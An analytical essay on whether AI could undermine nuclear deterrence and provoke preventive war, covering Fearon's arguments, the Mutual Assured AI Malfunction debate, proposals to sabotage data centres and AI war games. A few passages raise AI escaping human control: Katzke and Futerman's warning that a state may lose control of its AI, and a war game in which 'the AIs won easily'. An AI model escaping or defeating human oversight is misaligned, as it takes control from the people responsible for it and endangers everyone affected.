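In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon answers such claims one by one. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines at sea, launchers on the road, bombers in the air and hidden stores of warheads at nearly the same time. Sensors, missiles, software and people would have to carry out thousands of steps. If 1,000 steps were essential and each had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be 37 per cent. If each had a 99.99 per cent chance, it would be 90 per cent.

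Fearon accepts that a plan could survive some minor failures, so this calculation understates the attacker's chance of success. But he argues that nobody could know the true odds. No country can rehearse a surprise attack on another's entire nuclear force the way engineers can test an air traffic system in use. The attacker would have to rely on simulations, which rest on assumptions about an enemy that hides its weapons and its plans.

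An attacker that missed even one target could suffer enormous damage in retaliation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

The defender can also deliberately make the attacker's task harder by building decoys, hanging netting over roads or moving launchers when clouds block the view from space. It can make some choices at random, too. If a commander rolls a die to choose among six routes, no intelligence can predict the choice before the order goes out. Many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced AI.

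An attacker might instead try to stop retaliation by hacking the enemy's command system. To prevent this, Fearon suggests isolating that system from outside networks and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. A successful hack would probably disable the system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess. But retaliation may not depend on a working command system. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may order the commander to fire if a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders.

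Even near-perfect missile defence might not defeat nuclear deterrence, because missiles are only one way to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could use undersea drones or smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country along drug-trafficking routes. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

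### A wrestling match and an auction

Fearon concludes that a lead in AI would not bring back the world in which the stronger state could simply take what it wanted. A crisis between nuclear powers would still depend more on how much risk each side will accept than on which side is stronger, because the side losing on the battlefield can raise the danger, for example by threatening to use one or two nuclear weapons. The other side then has to accept the higher risk or back down. According to Winter-Levy, the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited influence over Moscow on matters Russia cares about deeply.

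Let V be the value to a state of winning such an auction and L its loss in a nuclear war, both compared with yielding. If holding out brings either victory or nuclear war, the state should accept a risk of nuclear war no higher than V/(V + L). Suppose L is 90 for both China and the United States, and V, the value of controlling Taiwan's future, is 10 for China and 3 for the United States. China would then accept a risk of up to 10 per cent (10/100) and the United States about 3 per cent (3/93), so the United States would drop out first, however good its army was.

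But AI could change the result without disarming China completely. If better strikes and defences halved the damage that China could do, the United States would accept a risk of about 6 per cent (3/48). To accept more risk than China would, it would have to reduce the damage by more than 70 per cent, from 90 to under 27. A first-strike capability too unreliable for any sane leader to use could therefore still give a country an advantage in bargaining. Fearon expects the weaker state to restore its forces before that happens. Kennedy's caution over Cuba, when the United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union, also suggests that partial protection may not reassure leaders much.

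### The limits of computation

Fearon relies partly on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that no computer can guarantee a complete picture of the battlefield. Lin (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, explains Geist's two reasons, one of which is that information may be wrong because a sensor is faulty or a report is a deliberate lie. To decide which data to ignore, an analyst needs a theory that the data cannot supply. In a radio interview on the website of KBIA (2023), an American public radio station, Geist said that more computing power cannot replace missing knowledge.

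The other reason is that the computing needed can grow much faster than the amount of data. Suppose satellites spot 100 vehicles, each of which could be a missile launcher or a decoy. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion combinations a second would need roughly 40,000 years to finish. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more vehicles in the same time. Real programs do not try every combination, but Geist argues that combining data from many sensors remains intractable in the hardest cases, which would make those cases intractable for a superintelligence too.

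Lin points out that this argument applies to the worst cases, while actual battlefields may be easier, and that an approximate answer can take far less computing than an exact one. Approximation may not help much against submarines, since an attacker that finds nearly all of them still faces retaliation from the rest. But it could help a great deal against mobile launchers, because the attacker can bombard the whole area where a launcher is likely to be.

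An attacker could also avoid some of the calculation by spying or hacking. The defender's officers know where its launchers are, so an attacker who stole their orders would not have to work out the positions from satellite images. Geist argues that there are limits to what a computer can infer from uncertain data, but a state with the best AI might be unusually good at stealing reliable data.

AI can also help a state hide its nuclear forces. Another review, Karadeniz's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025), describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which generate elaborate deceptions. Hendrycks and colleagues list such machines among the weapons that might undermine deterrence, but the machines could equally protect it by creating false targets. According to Lin, Geist thinks AI would be most useful to the state trying to keep its nuclear forces safe. That state knows its own weapons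 and can test countermeasures on them, while the attacker has to guess.

### Objections to the reply

Fearon's countermeasures address attacks that people have already imagined, and a superintelligence might find others. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash an enemy's commanders, but he considers such powers fanciful and doubts that anyone can plan for unlimited ones. The attacker would also have to trust the superintelligence. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Nobody could fully check that claim, and the country's survival would depend on it.

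A temporary advantage is easier to imagine than a permanent one. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy often succeeded in tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, though the United States never came close to being able to destroy its whole nuclear force. Fast progress in AI could create a larger temporary advantage if the defender needed years to respond.

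The outcome would depend heavily on whether the leading state had to build new equipment. Networks of satellites and interceptors take years to build, which gives a rival time to watch and prepare, whereas a new hacking tool may appear without warning. The rival could produce decoys and netting quickly, but not a new class of submarine. Lalwani says that a very fast takeoff, in which AI capabilities jump within a short time, could change her conclusion about deterrence.

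A leading state could also gain a great deal without invading anyone. Fearon argues that a nuclear power can resist coercion on truly vital interests, but states also have many less vital ones. A state with subnuclear dominance might disrupt its rival's satellites, weaken its alliances and take over disputed islands without doing anything the rival would fight a nuclear war over, and the combined loss could still be large. In Fearon's own model of preventive war, the declining state fears this kind of peace, in which the terms get worse for it over time. Nuclear weapons limit how much worse the terms can get but don't stop them from worsening.

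But military superiority does not always bring political control. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq despite its military power. Even its monopoly on the atomic bomb did not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin.

### Conventional war and Taiwan

Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defence in conventional war once more than one state had it. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting would make them easier to hit. Hacking might also discourage attacks, because a state that couldn't be sure its networks were free of intruders would have less confidence in complicated operations.

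Weisiger likewise argues that superior intelligence cannot guarantee victory against a competent enemy. If a defender tosses a coin to decide which of two roads to block, even a perfect strategist will run into the defending troops half the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was a gamble, though it looks brilliant in hindsight. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they might have surrounded the German army. AGI could identify the best plan available, but that plan could still fail. Weisiger adds that armies in Ukraine have answered each improvement in drones with jamming and nets. Fighting also destroys equipment so quickly that an army with AGI would depend on how fast its factories could replace the losses.

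The danger is greater if only one side has the technology. Fearon concedes that a state would gain a large advantage, at least briefly, if its AI could clear every intruder from its own networks and disable the enemy's networks. American bases and ships in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and better targeting could help China disable them at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Better targeting could also help Taiwan's defenders sink ships crossing the strait. Fearon thinks the United States can protect its conventional missiles as it protects its nuclear ones, by putting them on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. But that takes time, and the side that adopted AI first might act before the other was ready.

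Fearon accepts that nuclear weapons may not prevent every war between great powers. He names Taiwan, along with Berlin, Cuba and Kashmir, as an issue that states might care about enough to risk nuclear war. But he argues that the winner of a conventional battle over Taiwan still could not safely march on the loser's capital.

### Dangerous ways to preserve deterrence

Some measures to preserve deterrence are dangerous. Bombs that one state hid in another's cities could explode by accident or be stolen, and their discovery could start a war. Pimpale expects threatened states to enlarge their arsenals and to rely more on launching missiles as soon as they detect an attack, which would leave leaders only minutes to recognise a false alarm. States might do this before anyone had a working system for a disarming strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise argues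 that beliefs about technological progress can affect the risks countries take when they add AI to their nuclear forces.

Fearon concedes that an arms race to restore deterrence could be dangerous as well as expensive, and that better first-strike weapons could make a crisis worse if each side feared that the other was about to use them. AI could therefore raise the risk of preemptive war even if it gave nobody a good reason for preventive war. Fearon also thinks that a faster arrival of AGI could cause more panic. But he expects the most serious threats to come from small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons and to spread propaganda that destroys public trust.

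### What leaders would have to believe

If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI has little reason to start a preventive war, but its leaders may still start one if they disagree with him. Weisiger thinks military AI will be politically destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about how quickly it will change war. Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that a state would lose by attacking if it expects its rival's AI to bring gradual gains, but has a stronger reason to act first if it expects a sudden and decisive advantage.

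Chinese leaders who are mostly convinced by Fearon's argument may still prefer to sabotage American AI. Suppose they think there is a 90 per cent chance that the argument is right and a 10 per cent chance that American AI will disarm them. If they consider being disarmed as bad as a nuclear war, and believe that sabotage would certainly prevent it, they will prefer sabotage as long as its risk of causing a nuclear war is below 10 per cent. If sabotage would work only half the time, the limit falls to about 5 per cent. They might think that bombing American data centres would carry a much higher risk than that, but a covert cyberattack would not. They would also have a reason to act early, while their own missiles could still deter the United States from retaliating with full force.

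## Attacks on a rival's AI programme

A state that fears a rival's AI can try to steal it, copy it, outbuild it or attack it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette of RAND and Hiwot Demelash study when leaders would choose to attack. They find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

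### What makes a preventive attack more likely

The framework has four variables, which the newsletter Import AI quotes from the paper:

1. the characteristics of the expected shift in power;
2. how effective each kind of preventive attack would be;
3. what each kind would cost the attacker;
4. how far leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The first and third variables correspond to the drop in winning probability and the cost of war in the simple model of preventive war. The model omits the other two because it assumes that a war settles the dispute for good and that the stronger state later takes all it can. But an attack on an AI programme might settle little. If the rival can replace a ruined data centre in a year, the attacker gains at most a year and makes its enemy more determined. The fourth variable helps explain why the United States tolerated British and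 French nuclear weapons but considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese programmes.

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. Import AI points out that experts who convince policymakers that AI will be immensely powerful may also be giving them a reason to attack. But a government that first learns how powerful AI will be in the middle of a crisis could react worse than one that has had years to think about it.

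RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that doubt about what AGI will do might strengthen the pressure on leaders to act, but might also discourage them from taking great risks over a danger whose size and date they do not know. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's leading AIs were evidently improving themselves in an intelligence explosion, since that would remove much of the doubt.

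### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

The four variables suggest several reasons why the state that is ahead would be the more likely attacker. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, whereas a state that already has AGI has seen what it can do. The monopolist could also use its AGI to plan the attack and to defend itself against retaliation, so it might expect more success with smaller losses. The trailing state can steal or copy the leader's models instead of using force, while the leader has fewer alternatives if it wants to stay the only one with AGI.

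The simple model of preventive war and Schub's findings on unequal rivals point the same way.

A state with a monopoly on AGI has less to lose by waiting than a trailing state does. If it does nothing, it returns to rough equality with its rival, while a trailing state that does nothing may have to obey its rival. Suppose a trailing state sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival's AGI will be decisive, and a 40 per cent chance that an attack would stop it. If it considers domination as bad as a nuclear war, it should accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 12 per cent (0.3 × 0.4). Suppose a monopolist puts the same two probabilities at 80 and 60 per cent. It would accept a risk of up to 48 per cent if losing its monopoly were as bad as a nuclear war, but only 16 per cent if that loss were a third as bad. If the loss were less than a quarter as bad, the trailing state would be the more likely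 attacker. Which state is more likely to attack therefore depends on how much worse leaders consider domination than the loss of a monopoly.

A monopoly might also end before a government could act on it. A government could easily spend all of a seven-month lead deciding whether its AI was AGI. The United States had an atomic monopoly for four years and still did not use it to attack the Soviet Union.

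The RAND version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the same finding to preventive attacks, a broader category than wars. A cyberattack on a rival's laboratory could be fairly likely even if a war is not, and much of the debate about AI sabotage concerns whether such an attack would lead to war.

### A race that defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the beliefs of those who support an American race to superintelligence. They then try to show that if those beliefs are true, the race is too dangerous to run. Their argument about war has five steps.

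1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage.
2. States understand this and care above all about their own survival.
3. A state therefore sees a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its existence.
4. It has to act before the project succeeds, because afterwards it could not resist.
5. It may judge a limited attack less dangerous than waiting.

So a state that races gives its rivals a reason to attack it.

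The first step holds only if superintelligence undermines nuclear deterrence and arrives as a sudden leap, since otherwise other states could keep up. If Fearon is right that AI cannot undermine nuclear deterrence, both the argument for racing and the argument that racing leads to war fail.

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as the superintelligence it feared. The fifth step therefore requires the attacker to believe that it can keep the fighting limited. They think the attacker might believe this because the other side would also want to avoid a nuclear war, and because a cyberattack or conventional strike might seem less likely to start one. They call such an attack preemptive, though it would be preventive in the sense used here.

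Katzke and Futerman describe three ways a racing state could escape attack. Its rivals might not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but that contradicts the second step. It might try to hide the project, but this would need too much equipment to stay secret. Or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but then the state's own victory would be far from certain.

Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, as Delaney notes in the IAPS essay on deterrence. If Beijing shared that doubt, which is a realistic possibility, it might not attack an American project. But the United States would then have no race to win, and fear of losing one to China is the main argument for hurrying.

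Katzke and Futerman argue that even a state that escaped attack would face two more dangers. It might lose control of its AI system, and a system that can defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could become too powerful for democratic checks to restrain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose each state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If each valued racing alone at 5 instead, they would face the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing whatever the other does.

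Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against someone who is sure that superintelligence would be decisive. A government that sees a 20 per cent chance of that might keep building larger models for commercial reasons, without deciding to race, and still alarm a rival that puts the chance at 60 per cent.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some writers have proposed using the threat of attack to promote stability. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, called for an international halt to frontier AI. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, he wrote that countries in such an agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty at first. Under this arrangement, called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), states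 expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with the only superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals, and that no rival would trust its promise not to, a case of the commitment problem. In their account, the most likely route to such a lead is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. States would therefore want to stop a rival's recursion, and for now they could, because frontier AI needs large data centres that are hard to put underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of the best chips is fragile.

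States would begin with talks and warnings, move to low-level sabotage, and threaten physical attacks only if a rival persisted. They would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable. They would also avoid protecting their own AI projects so heavily that rivals lost hope of stopping them, and would gradually add inspections. The hope is that governments that expect sabotage will not bid for dominance, so nobody has to carry out the worst threats. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article presenting the idea, predicts that this will become the default relationship between AI powers.

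The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power deters attack because it could retaliate. MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a state disables a threatening project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compared this to how the United States has tried to disable Iran's nuclear programme. They wrote in September 2025, three months after the American strikes. A second and much larger war followed in February 2026, so the example now suggests that sabotage by force can lead to repeated fighting. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

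An example shows how reliable the threat of sabotage has to be. Suppose a bid for dominance costs a state 10, has an even chance of success if nobody interferes, and brings a prize worth 100. Without interference, its expected value is 40 (0.5 × 100 − 10). If sabotage were certain to stop the bid, the state would lose the 10 and gain nothing, so it should not try. But if sabotage would fail more than one time in five, the bid is still worth making.

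### The case against MAIM, and the replies

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, three RAND researchers, raised several objections that other critics have built on, and Mazarr restates them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. To cripple a rival's AI, a state would have to hit hundreds of targets in the rival's homeland, which neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons. The attacker would also rarely know enough about the rival's progress to justify starting a war, and it would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to strike.

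Hendrycks and Khoja dispute that the targets are so dispersed, since the largest training projects depend on a few enormous sites. The disagreement is partly about what sabotage has to achieve. A state might interrupt one training run by disabling one site, but a determined government could take over other data centres and continue. An attack on a few sites would therefore be more likely to delay a rival than to stop it, and might have to be repeated.

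The objection that states have poor intelligence about each other's AI programmes is harder to answer. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. Companies already keep some of their best models in-house for weeks or months. A foreign government can photograph a data centre, but it cannot tell from the picture whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race towards superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but poor visibility is a bigger problem for a policy that requires states to act on what they see.

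Hendrycks and Khoja say that a huge fleet of AIs developing its own successors without human help would clearly justify sabotage. But AI research is being automated gradually. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. If the threshold for sabotage were full automation, a rival might notice too late. If it were completing half of such tasks unaided, OpenAI would have almost reached it without any international crisis.

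Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that a state can approach superintelligence in steps too small to provoke an attack, which they call a "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold. But everyone could see the damage from such a cyberattack, while a state might cross a line in AI research without its rivals knowing.

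David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if it turned out to be faster.

Rehman and his colleagues also doubt that sabotage is much of a punishment. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so it might as well try. In the calculation above, the only extra loss from trying is the 10 already spent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful against a state that kept going, because it would make that state spend money on protection and encourage it to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as a recursion.

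The most serious objection is that such attacks could escalate. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia and could easily misread what it sees. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country might be able to deter sabotage of its AI programme. In 2018 the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

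Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They also hold that the race creates the danger of escalation, and that rules about who may sabotage what would reduce that danger. They may be right about its source, but MAIM would also make governments more used to the idea of attacking data centres. If leaders came to see such attacks as routine, with few consequences for themselves, they would need less evidence to order one, as the calculations based on Debs and Monteiro's work imply. A target that did not share this view might treat such an attack as the start of a war.

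The two camps give opposite advice about protecting data centres. MAIM depends on rivals being able to damage each other's AI projects, so its supporters discourage states from making those projects invulnerable. Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and defend the projects so that no attack would succeed. He calls this alternative Resilient Equilibrium and compares it to the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour making AI systems more resilient over slowing progress, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

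Mazarr recommends protecting American AI projects because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, none of which gives either side a decisive lead. If he is wrong, a well-protected American project would frighten China more than a vulnerable one. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI sector, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

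### Delaney's estimate

Most writers on MAIM do not say how likely it is to work. In the IAPS essay, Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | about 60% |
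| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. Lowering each by ten points gives 15 per cent, and raising each by ten points gives 39 per cent.

Delaney doubts the second premise mainly because China may fear retaliation or expect to catch up anyway. He also thinks Chinese officials may find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin attacking AI facilities, although such attacks would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. On the third premise, he notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so Washington might mistake a real threat for a bluff. A government that started with minor sabotage and increased it step by step could show that it was serious before anyone fired a missile.

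Delaney's figures also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China seriously disrupts American AI and the United States does not back down. In some of those cases American companies would move training to better-protected data centres, but others could end in war. This is hard to reconcile with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely, unless most such clashes stay limited. Delaney's numbers are one researcher's judgements, and he treats the premises as largely independent even though China would be less willing to act if it expected the United States to fight.

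Delaney says that whether people should want MAIM to work depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one the United States dominates. People who disagree about these questions will want opposite policies. A supporter of MAIM might build data centres far from towns and military bases so that an attack would kill fewer people, while an opponent might threaten severe retaliation for any attack on data centres.

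### Jacob Stokes and the bombing headlines

*Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes that CNAS published on 27 August 2026, made the idea of attacking data centres international news in September. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific programme.

The report advises the government to run a "scenario exercise" on when and how Washington might try to block a Chinese AGI, and calls for diplomatic channels with China on AI, including AGI. Its recommendations do not include an attack on China, but its text does discuss force. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage on what a "laggard state" might do to a rival that was ahead, including sabotage by infiltrators or hackers. Stokes writes there that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale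 retaliation". He calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez.com.

Stokes's reported remarks went somewhat further than the recommended discussion exercise, but what he proposed was still planning. 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a Chinese video report, reports him as saying that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need for a strike on data centres that train and run AGI in China. He reportedly compared this to how Cold War policymakers learned to understand nuclear weapons, working from the science to the policy.

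The headlines left out most of these distinctions. Wilkins's article in Futurism said a former official thought it was time to consider strikes, and Wilkins opened it by mocking the "brilliant idea" of bombing Chinese data centres. A week later, WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026) told German readers that the United States "should" bomb the data centres. Within about two weeks, the coverage had turned a recommendation to study a possible intervention into a recommendation to attack.

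Chinese commentators reacted angrily to the proposal to attack Chinese data centres. 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reported criticism of it as "reckless in the extreme". The criticism was that Stokes had used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, and was pushing technological competition towards open war. 看看新闻全球眼 interviewed Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai. Its headline attributed such talk to American anxiety about China's progress.

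These reactions came from the media and one researcher, so they are weak evidence of what the Chinese government believes. Chinese officials can read the report for themselves and presumably know that a think tank has no authority to order airstrikes. But they may wonder whether a former official is saying publicly what serving officials are discussing in private. If they decide that he is, they have a reason to hide or protect their data centres, which would make it harder for Washington to judge how advanced China's AI programme is.

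### Attacks on data centres in wartime

States have already attacked data centres, though for reasons other than setting back a rival's AI programme. In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and interrupted power, and water used to put out fires caused further damage. Customers in the region lost cloud services, and Amazon advised them to move their work elsewhere.

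These attacks confirm that a large data centre is easy to find and hard to protect from cheap weapons, as MAIM's supporters say. They also support the critics' point that customers can move at least some of their computing elsewhere. They are poor evidence about how a great power would react to an attack on its AI programme, because Iran was already at war with the United States, and the data centres were in third countries and served ordinary businesses. Losing them did not stop American companies from training new models.

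### War games

Nobody has seen a crisis between great powers over AGI, so some researchers have asked people to act one out. In the board game Intelligence Rising, teams represent governments and AI companies as AI becomes more powerful. There are usually four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). The developers drew their main conclusions from what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years. Companies generally raced, and often told governments that safety came first while giving it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI but did not stop it, and made relations between the players less stable.

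The military attacks in the game fit the argument that fear of decline leads to war, but the game's design may have encouraged them. If the rules make advanced AI decisive and players know it, the game builds in the premise that AI strategists dispute most. Fearon, for example, could accept every result and still argue that real AI would not work like the AI in the game. Players can also start a war without putting their own families at risk. Finally, a report that attacks happened "sometimes" across 43 games does not give a rate that anyone could apply to real governments.

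RAND has designed its exercises differently. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, a scenario in RAND's Day After AGI series. Each exercise in the series presents participants with an acute crisis for American security or the economy that is also a sign of where AI is heading. A facilitator playing the national security adviser leads a discussion of what the crisis means and how the government should respond. The exercises can reveal gaps in American plans, such as a decision that no agency has the authority to make. They are less suited to predicting whether China would attack, because the participants are working out an American response.

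Small changes in a scenario can reverse the result. In one informal game, the players assumed that the American government was competent and very worried about AI, and it secured an international pause that kept humans in control. In another, China was the competent and worried country, and the AIs won easily. China had less leverage to secure a pause because it had less compute and less international influence. Each version was played only once, so the difference could also have come from the players.

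Repeating a game a few times would not help much. If players generally attacked in 60 per cent of games, there would still be about a one-in-six chance of seeing no attack in two games (0.4² = 0.16). War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, which discusses nuclear war games, argues that much of the value of a game played only once or twice comes from seeing how players reach their decisions. For AI, it would be useful to know what evidence persuades a team that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone asks how reliable that evidence is.

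## War through misjudging who is ahead

A team in a war game may attack because it has misjudged how far its rival has progressed, and a government can make the same mistake. Two countries can go to war even when the balance of power between them is stable, because each overestimates its chances of winning or because one wrongly expects to decline.

### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose two countries are in a dispute, and without AI each would have an even chance of winning a war over it. Win or lose, each would lose the equivalent of a fifth of what is at stake by fighting. If each believes that its own AI adds 25 percentage points to its chances, each expects a 75 per cent chance of winning. War then seems to be worth 0.55 of the stake to each country (0.75 − 0.2), and no division can give both that much. If each believed that its AI added only 15 points, war would seem to be worth 0.45 (0.65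 − 0.2), and an even split would satisfy both.

This kind of optimism matters less as war becomes more destructive. If each side would lose more in the fighting than half of what is at stake is worth, an equal split is better for both, even if each is certain of victory. The losses in a nuclear war would be far greater than that. Optimism could therefore start a war between nuclear powers only if their leaders also believed, perhaps wrongly, that the fighting would stay limited.

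A state that wrongly expects to decline reasons as it would in a real commitment problem, but from a false forecast. The two cases differ in whether war would still happen if both governments had the same accurate estimate of the balance of power. If a state has only imagined its rival's progress, an accurate estimate would remove its motive for war. Germany's generals in 1914 were largely right that the Russian army was growing, so they would still have had theirs.

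Two states can each expect to lose ground to the other only if at least one of them misreads the facts. Washington might worry about China's engineers while Beijing worries about American computing power, and each could conclude that it should act soon.

### Why AI is hard to count

In the late 1950s, many American officials feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Some estimates put the Soviet total in the hundreds by the early 1960s. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, which meant that the United States was ahead.

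Satellites can't settle a dispute about AI in this way. Test scores are the nearest substitute, and they can mislead in either direction. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on questions like those in the test, while testers who don't know how to use a foreign model well may underrate it. Few public tests resemble anything an armed force does, and skill at one task may not carry over to another. Kimi K3, for example, did very well at designing web pages and much worse at hacking.

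Secret models add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that publicly available Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If each country could be hiding up to eight months of further progress, the United States could be anywhere from fifteen months ahead to one month behind. Both governments could look at the same public evidence and honestly disagree about who was ahead.

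Software also changes faster than intelligence services usually work. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, has typically released a major model about every six months, so an estimate that took four months to prepare would be up to date for only two. Engineers can also make an existing model much more useful by giving it better tools, and an army can install the improved version on thousands of drones overnight.

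A government could try to correct a rival's mistake by showing what its AI can do, but some abilities lose their value once the rival has seen them. If American hackers proved that they could switch off a Chinese radar, Chinese engineers would look for the flaw and repair it. Claiming the ability without proving it would not help much, because a weaker state would claim the same.

Leaders may also misjudge their own side. They depend on information from companies that profit from optimistic claims and from officers whose careers may be tied to a new system. Until a war starts, nobody can be sure how well the system will work against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.

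### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether slower progress would make such mistakes less dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she describes a "pre-AGI zone" in which states know little about each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks states have ways to manage the risk, but that a long period of ambiguity gives them more chances to miscalculate, while a faster and more open race would lead them to similar expectations sooner. She also sees AGI less as a weapon than as "cognitive infrastructure" that could help governments predict events and understand each other.

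Brundage thinks fierce competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security, and that this is already happening among commercial developers. So far this has led to flawed consumer products, but he fears that with more capable AI it could lead to a catastrophic security failure. A race also leaves less time to write careful rules and gives everyone a reason to resist them.

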